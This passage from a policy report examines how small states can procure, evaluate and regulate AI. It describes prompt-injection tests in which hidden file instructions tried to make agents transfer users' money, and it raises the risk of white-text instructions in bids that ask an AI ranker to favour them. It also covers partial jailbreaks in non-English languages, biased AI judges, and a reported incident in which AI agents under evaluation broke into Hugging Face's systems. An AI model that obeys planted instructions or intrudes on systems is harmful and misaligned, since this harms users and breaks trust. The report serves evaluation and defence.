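- The supplier lists its sources of training data, its subcontractors and the countries where they operate.

The third requirement would help most with monitoring and the fourth with leaving a supplier. But notice of a model change is useful only to someone who can judge its effects, and a regulator with three staff could hardly run an abandoned model itself. Clauses also go out of date, and VA officials told GAO that their department's standard wording for AI already had. Shareef concedes that small states' contracts are often too small to give them real leverage, so a supplier can refuse the requirements.

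Certification lets many buyers rely on a single check of a product by an independent body. A country outside the EU could ask for products that meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although most of those requirements apply only from December 2027. The American standards institute NIST told GAO that universal tests for AI do not exist yet because the systems vary so much. A certificate also covers a particular version under particular conditions, so FEMA could not have learned from one how its damage model would perform in a region missing from the training images.

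Joint purchasing spreads the fixed cost of careful buying across several countries. Suppose the seven stages take three years of a specialist's time, at $150,000 a year. That adds 90 percent to the cost of a $500,000 system but less than 1 percent to that of a $50 million one. A small ministry may therefore be right to skip the checks to save money, unless the system can do serious harm. If ten countries shared the work, each would pay $45,000 plus the cost of its local tests.

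Shareef recommends collective bargaining through bodies such as the Caribbean Community, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission. The American government already buys this way through the General Services Administration (GSA), which signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August 2025 for use by all federal agencies. For its own chatbot platform, GSA is seeking to pay by use instead of by licence, because it expects most employees to use the tools only a little.

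Joint contracts have drawbacks too. FEMA bought its disaster-planning tool through an existing contract to save time, but then could not require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase. The members of the Caribbean Community have fewer than 20 million inhabitants in total, most of them in Haiti, so even together they are a modest customer. They would also have to agree on one specification, and a single supplier's failure could disrupt services in all of them. Joint contracts are easiest for products that every member uses in similar ways, such as office software or translation into a common language.

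The cheapest remedy for a lack of specialists is to wait for larger buyers to go first. A senior GSA official compared AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista. A small country that buys two years later can see which companies have lasted and what their products actually cost, but it may learn little about what went wrong. GAO examined purchases by four American agencies and found that none systematically recorded what it had learned. VA kept no such record for its failed suicide-prevention tool, even though it was buying others for the same purpose. All four agencies have agreed to collect such lessons.

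Waiting works better for general products than for software adapted to one country. It fails when a supplier adds AI to software that a ministry already uses. Existing contracts should therefore at least require the supplier to announce new AI features and let the ministry switch them off.

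## Can countries share, borrow or automate the expertise they lack?

Countries can buy software, test AI models and set up a regulator together. They can also take advice from abroad or give some of the work to AI models. These options reduce the fixed cost of expertise, which is hardest for small countries to bear. They help less in a populous country whose government has not created posts for AI policy specialists.

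### Three joint tests

The main forum for shared testing is a network of AI security institutes formed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Singapore, with 6 million people, is the least populous member. Malta, Estonia and the EU's other small states take part only through the AI Office.

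*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written at the American think tank CSIS just before the network's first meeting, argued that the institutes could save time and money by dividing up research instead of repeating it. It also warned that cooperation takes staff time, and that many international bodies compete for the few officials who know the subject.

The network has published three joint tests.

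| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Singapore (languages) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (languages) | Two unnamed models (fraud and data leaks) |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 translated prompts, plus cybersecurity tests | 156 tasks per language, plus cybersecurity tests |

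NIST explains that two of the benchmarks in the first test were probably too easy to show differences between good models, but the three institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to work together.

In the second test, the institutes translated the prompts, Singapore ran the models, and fluent speakers at each institute marked the answers in their own languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An AI model also marked the answers, and human reviewers found errors in its marking, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for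 AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The cybersecurity part was much larger, with over 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for AI agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report of the same title.

A country that can supply a few fluent reviewers therefore gets a test in its own language without building one, which is useful for a small administration.

The third test was about agents. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. One model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other 23 percent (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The better model's pass rate ranged from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language.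 With 156 tasks and a single run, a result of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. The pass rates also overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could fail a task by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to operate a tool.

These results are of limited use to a buyer. The reports do not say which model got which score, since the network's aim was to improve testing methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint test by the network after July 2025, and companies have replaced most of their models since then. Two institutes can also work together without the rest of the network. In Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*, Singapore and South Korea describe 12 realistic tasks that agents sometimes completed while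 mishandling data.

The network's written advice may be more useful to non-members than its scores. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points on which members agree, including that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises French advice for evaluators with few resources, which a ministry with two evaluators could follow. The advice is to identify the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it, then run a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

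### Taking part and being in charge

Adan and colleagues examined what each institute did in the three tests. They distinguish authority over a test's design (deciding what counts as harm and how to score it) from authority over its resources, such as computers, money and access to the models. In all three tests, the institutes that led also ran the models.

In the second test, Kenya's staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in either test. There is no record of Canada doing so either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles, but published documents cannot show whether they did. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*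 (2025), the AI Office was one of only three members to run the tests of agents in the cybersecurity part.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found only two whose teams could design, run and publish their work largely as they wished. One was Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda, which needed about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, paid for by a grant. A Spanish-led study of software that reads fetal ultrasound scans, for which hospitals in five African countries supplied images, ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. For work of this kind, expertise and authority were scarcer than computers. The sample is small. Adan and colleagues also concede that their definition of independence includes the ability to run tests, so part of the link between independence and that ability is true by definition.

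They propose conditions that a joint test should meet:

- Each participant leads at least one part of the test, including its scoring.
- Each has its own access to the models and computing power.
- The terms of access are in writing and last several years.
- Somebody checks the automated marking separately in each language.
- Participants may publish on their own and keep using the data and tools.

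Meeting the second condition costs money, and a country with two evaluators may reasonably prefer to let someone else run the machines. The last condition costs little and matters more to such a country, because it lets the evaluators repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

### Rwanda's offer to test for Africa

At a meeting during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, said that the country's National AI Agency was ready to host shared AI testing and help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems. He said that most states could not assess a frontier model and would not be able to for years, and that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial", KT Press reported. At the same event, Estonia's president, Alar Karis, called for common evaluation methods and more technical capacity in countries that lack it.

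Most states have neither the staff nor the access to test new AI models. Even the EU's AI Office struggled to hire testers, and Britain's institute lost access to new models for 17 days when the White House intervened.

A shared testing centre makes more economic sense than separate national ones. IFP estimated that a minimal centre would cost $26 million a year. If Rwanda, with about 14 million people, paid for one alone, it would cost about $1.90 per person, a lot for a country where average income is around $1,000 a year. Split among Africa's 1.5 billion people, it would cost less than 2 cents each. Salaries in Kigali would also be lower than the American ones IFP assumed, although the best candidates can find work abroad.

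Staffing is the weak point. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. He found two people, both booked for the year. This is only one person's search, but the centre would need the same skill. Whitehead (2026), in *'A Market, Not a Participant'*, reports that the agency won approval only in June 2026 and gives no budget or timetable for it.

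Rwanda could recruit from the rest of the continent, and Kenya is the obvious partner. Kenya's institute already belongs to the international network and has a permanent team with a multi-year mandate, although Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing power. If Rwanda and Kenya each built a centre, they would compete for the same people.

A regional centre could also repeat the problem that Adan and colleagues describe. If Rwanda ran all the tests and Malawi or Togo only supplied translations, Malawi and Togo would depend on Kigali instead of Singapore. That might still be an improvement, since an African centre is more likely to test the languages and frauds that matter in Africa. It could start with open-weight models and products on sale, which it can test without anyone's permission.

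### Scientific panels

Countries can share expert judgment through a joint panel. The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a Scientific Panel for the AI Act, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, evaluation methods and cross-border cases.

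The AI Act also lets a member state call on panel members to support its enforcement, though it may have to pay a fee. If a recruitment firm in Cyprus defended itself with statistics that the communications regulator could not follow, an expert from the panel might find a flaw in a day. The regulator would still have to collect the data and notice that the defence needed checking. The panel mainly covers general-purpose models, so it may be less help with the local cases that small authorities will mostly handle.

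Member states can also share the regulatory sandboxes that the Act requires each of them to offer companies. Several states may run one together, or join an existing one if it serves their own companies equally well. If a sandbox needs four staff, the three Baltic states would need 12 for separate sandboxes and perhaps five or six for a joint one. Each state would still need someone to explain its own employment or health law to the companies taking part.

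The UN's panel covers every country. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report calls the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI "embryonic" (quoted in The Indian Express).

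The panel can work quickly. On 21 September it published an analysis of an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Few governments could have investigated that incident themselves. The panel also notes that no single company or country is likely to see enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A fault that harms one inhabitant in a million each year would appear about once every two years in Malta and about 450 times a year in the EU.

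The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* criticises the founding resolution because it does not specify how the panel would set its rules of procedure. A plenary of all member states sets these rules for the UN-backed panels on climate and biodiversity. A plenary would give Tuvalu the same formal say as China over matters such as conflicts of interest, but Tuvalu would have to send someone, and government approval tends to slow reports down. The present arrangement may be better for a small state that mainly wants to read the findings.

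### Shared money, telephones and medicines

Small countries have pooled regulators before. Six independent island states and two British island territories share the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, which has issued their common currency since 1983. Together they have a little over 600,000 inhabitants. In 2000, five of them signed a treaty creating a common telecommunications body, ECTEL. It prepares common rules and assesses licence applications, while each state keeps a small national commission and makes the final decision on licences.

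Several conditions helped the islands share expertise. They had shared a currency since colonial times and had the same official language, similar laws and a common supreme court. The work was nearly identical in each state because the same company, Cable & Wireless, dominated their telephone markets, and no island alone could bargain with it on equal terms. Both bodies have their own income, from the central bank's reserves and from fees paid by telecoms companies, so they depend less on yearly contributions from finance ministries. Telecoms companies also needed a licence to use the airwaves legally.

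Countries can share the work of regulating medicines without setting up a common regulator. A small regulator may use a larger one's assessment of a new drug, a practice called reliance. It checks that the product is the same and is made in the same way, then reads the larger regulator's report. It also has to consider local differences such as climate. A company that sells in Europe normally tests how long its tablets last at 25°C, but regulators in many tropical countries ask for results at 30°C and higher humidity. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance encourages reliance but leaves the relying regulator responsible for its decision. The EU goes further and issues a single authorisation for many new medicines, valid in Malta as well as Germany. Two national regulators lead the assessment on behalf of all.

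AI shares only some of these conditions.

| | Telecoms in the Eastern Caribbean | Medicines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the product the same everywhere? | Largely | Yes | General-purpose models yes, locally adapted systems no |
| Does the seller need permission? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Does the product stay the same? | Changes slowly | Yes, unless the maker applies to change it | Often changes within months |
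| Is there an agreed way to assess it? | Yes | Yes | Still developing |
| Who pays for the shared work? | Fees from operators | Mostly fees from manufacturers | Mostly governments |

The biggest difference between regulating drugs and regulating AI is that drugs need approval before sale, so a drug company has to hand over its trial data. An AI developer can offer a chatbot in Grenada on the day of its release, with no approval for Grenada to withhold. The EU comes closest to changing this because its AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, but a Caribbean AI regulator would represent a market too small for most developers to worry about.

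The medicines model therefore suits AI better than the Caribbean one. A small state can rely on a foreign institute's test of a general-purpose model, check which version it covered, and run its own short test in the local language, the equivalent of the storage test at 30°C. But foreign institutes do not always publish their results, whereas many larger medicines regulators routinely publish detailed assessments. A common body makes more sense for countries that already share laws and courts, as the Eastern Caribbean states do, and it could start with a few specialists inside an existing institution.

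### Advisers, citizens abroad and a playbook

Borrowing specialists is the quickest remedy but often the least durable. Elliot Berg's *Rethinking Technical Cooperation* (1993), a UNDP-commissioned study of aid-funded advisers in Africa, found that they were fairly good at getting a particular job done but much worse at strengthening local institutions. The study is old and does not cover AI, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether foreign advice on AI improved a government's decisions. Still, Berg's finding is a reasonable guide to which jobs to give outsiders. A consultant can review a single contract, but someone local should be responsible for a fraud model that needs checking every few months.

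Citizens abroad may know the country better than a consultant does. St Kitts and Nevis has about 47,000 people at home and 2.4 nationals abroad for each of them, which implies about 113,000 abroad. Those abroad would include about 70 AI researchers and inventors at the US rate per person, while the population at home would include one or two at India's rate. The true numbers are unknown, and emigrants may not work in AI at the same rate as their new neighbours, but the country's best evaluator probably lives abroad.

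A UNDP programme called TOKTEN, which started in Turkey in 1977, brought expatriate professionals home for short volunteer assignments. Governments can now ask expatriates for two hours a month by video call instead. But an expatriate who works for an AI company cannot judge that company's bid for a government contract, and an employer may forbid outside advice altogether.

Training takes longer and uses staff time as well as money. A ministry that sends one of its two evaluators to a foreign institute for six months has only one left during that time. The joint tests offer training that takes less staff time and money, because Kenyan staff learned by doing part of the work from Kenya. They also became co-authors of the results.

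Broad courses also help. They may teach a caseworker to notice that a program's answers are wrong, though they will not turn the caseworker into an evaluator. IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) gives two examples. Estonia trains about 10 percent of its public employees in digital skills each year. Rwanda has hosted a branch of the American university Carnegie Mellon since 2011, and the branch teaches AI and computer engineering at master's level.

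IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, compiled the playbook with Rwanda's technology ministry for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries that Singapore helped to found in 1992. Some contributors are fairly large for a group of small states, such as Cambodia and Zambia, which each have well over 10 million people. When Singapore asked members about their difficulties, they cited a lack of expertise, money and data, as well as small markets.

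The playbook is mainly short examples from members, interspersed with general advice. One suggestion is to start with existing laws, such as those on personal data, before writing new ones, as the Cayman Islands plan to do. An official with a week to write a first policy would find it useful. However, the governments described their own projects, and the playbook has little information on how well they worked. It also dates from September 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, though IMDA planned to update it regularly.

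Advisers bring assumptions from home. A European might recommend a law like the AI Act, which requires expertise in seven fields, too many for a country of 100,000 people. A Singaporean might recommend voluntary rules like Singapore's, which a weaker government could not back up. The two testing toolkits the playbook describes, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, both come from Singapore. They are free and open to inspection, but a country that adopts them also adopts their developers' choice of what to test. Advisers can also have commercial or diplomatic interests. OpenAI's agreements with governments, for example, are part of a programme it coordinates with the US government.

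A ministry can protect itself by asking two advisers from countries with different systems and looking at where they disagree, but somebody in the ministry then has to decide between them.

### What AI models can do for a small ministry

An AI model costs a ministry far less than a consultant and is available at any hour. It can help with at least four tasks that AI policy specialists do.

| Task | Work for the model | Work left for a person |
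|---|---|---|
| Following foreign law | Translate and summarise new rules and guidance | Compare important passages with the original text |
| Drafting | Write a first version of guidance or a contract clause | Decide whether it fits national law |
| Comparing bids | Put the offers into one table and list what is missing | Set the criteria and check prices and promises |
| Running published tests | Install free testing software, run it and tabulate results | Choose a test that suits the decision and read a sample of answers |

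Automation could save days each month for a single official whose post combines several functions. In the first half of 2024, Finland tried generative AI for drafting legislation, using the EU's Data Act and related laws as test material and only Finnish language models. The playbook describes the trial's aims but doesn't report how much time the AI saved or what mistakes it made.

The network's third joint test gives a rough idea of how often AI agents failed in mid-2025. In English, they failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks, though problems with the simulated tools explain some of the failures. Newer models are much more capable, so a ministry should test them on its own work instead of relying on that figure.

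For a small country, the fairest comparison may be between an AI model and an empty post. Mostly correct work sounds much better than no work, but people can see that a post is empty and allow for it. A mistake in a confident memo can go straight into a law, particularly if nobody on staff has the expertise to write such a memo.

If a model summarises 200 changes in foreign AI law in a year and gets six wrong, an official who checks 30 summaries at random against the originals has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, but will on average miss about five of the six. It would be better to check the summaries the ministry is about to act on, which takes someone who knows which ones matter.

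A second AI model can help with checking, but only to a limited extent. In the network's third test, two AI models marked the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreements were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the models were usually more lenient than the humans. When a task asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both models treated the request as harmless. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. A government working in Samoan or Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, should still expect AI checking to be weakest in that language, where it also has the fewest people to correct mistakes.

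An inexpensive way to test a model's accuracy is to give it questions to which the ministry already knows the answers. If a caseworker writes 20 questions and the model gets them all right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 100 questions and no mistakes, the upper limit falls to 3 percent. An experienced caseworker with no knowledge of machine learning could perhaps write 100 good questions in a week.

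### When the supplier's model is the judge

A further problem with using an AI model to compare bids is that one of the bidders may have made the model. A ministry that has ChatGPT on its computers could easily ask it to compare an offer from OpenAI with one from Google. The answer could be biased even if nobody at OpenAI interfered. AI models acting as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, and they might favour their maker's products too. Vij and colleagues chose the judge for the second joint test from a different family than the models it marked, to avoid this kind of bias.

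A small government can take the same precaution by using a model from a company that is not bidding, or an open-weight model on its own computers. Either choice also prevents a bidder from seeing its rivals' prices. The government can remove the bidders' names, and repeat the comparison with the bids in a different order to see whether the ranking changes. A bidder could also hide an instruction in white text for any AI model reading the file to rank its bid first, much like the hidden instructions in the third joint test. The people awarding the contract should therefore read the leading bids themselves.

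Some conflicts of interest have no simple remedy. If a country has a nationwide agreement with one developer and uses that developer's model to draft its AI law, the draft might omit a duty the company would dislike, and an official without legal training would not notice the omission. Running the same request through a rival's model would reveal some of these gaps, but not those that both companies prefer.

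### What has to stay at home

Each route leaves some work that only people in the country can do. For a shared test, someone has to say which language, fraud or public service it should cover. To rely on a foreign assessment, an official has to know which version the testers examined and how its use at home differs from the use they tested. To consult a panel or an adviser, the government has to ask a precise question and be able to tell when the answer would suit another country better. Using an AI model requires all of this, plus someone to decide which parts of its output to check.

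These people do not need the expertise of a testing institute's staff. An experienced caseworker, a lawyer and one technically trained official could together ask most of the questions, provided their ministers give them time and listen to the answers. A country of 50,000 people can probably find three such people, though it may have trouble keeping them. A populous country with a weak administration has thousands of them but may never have asked them to review a contract.
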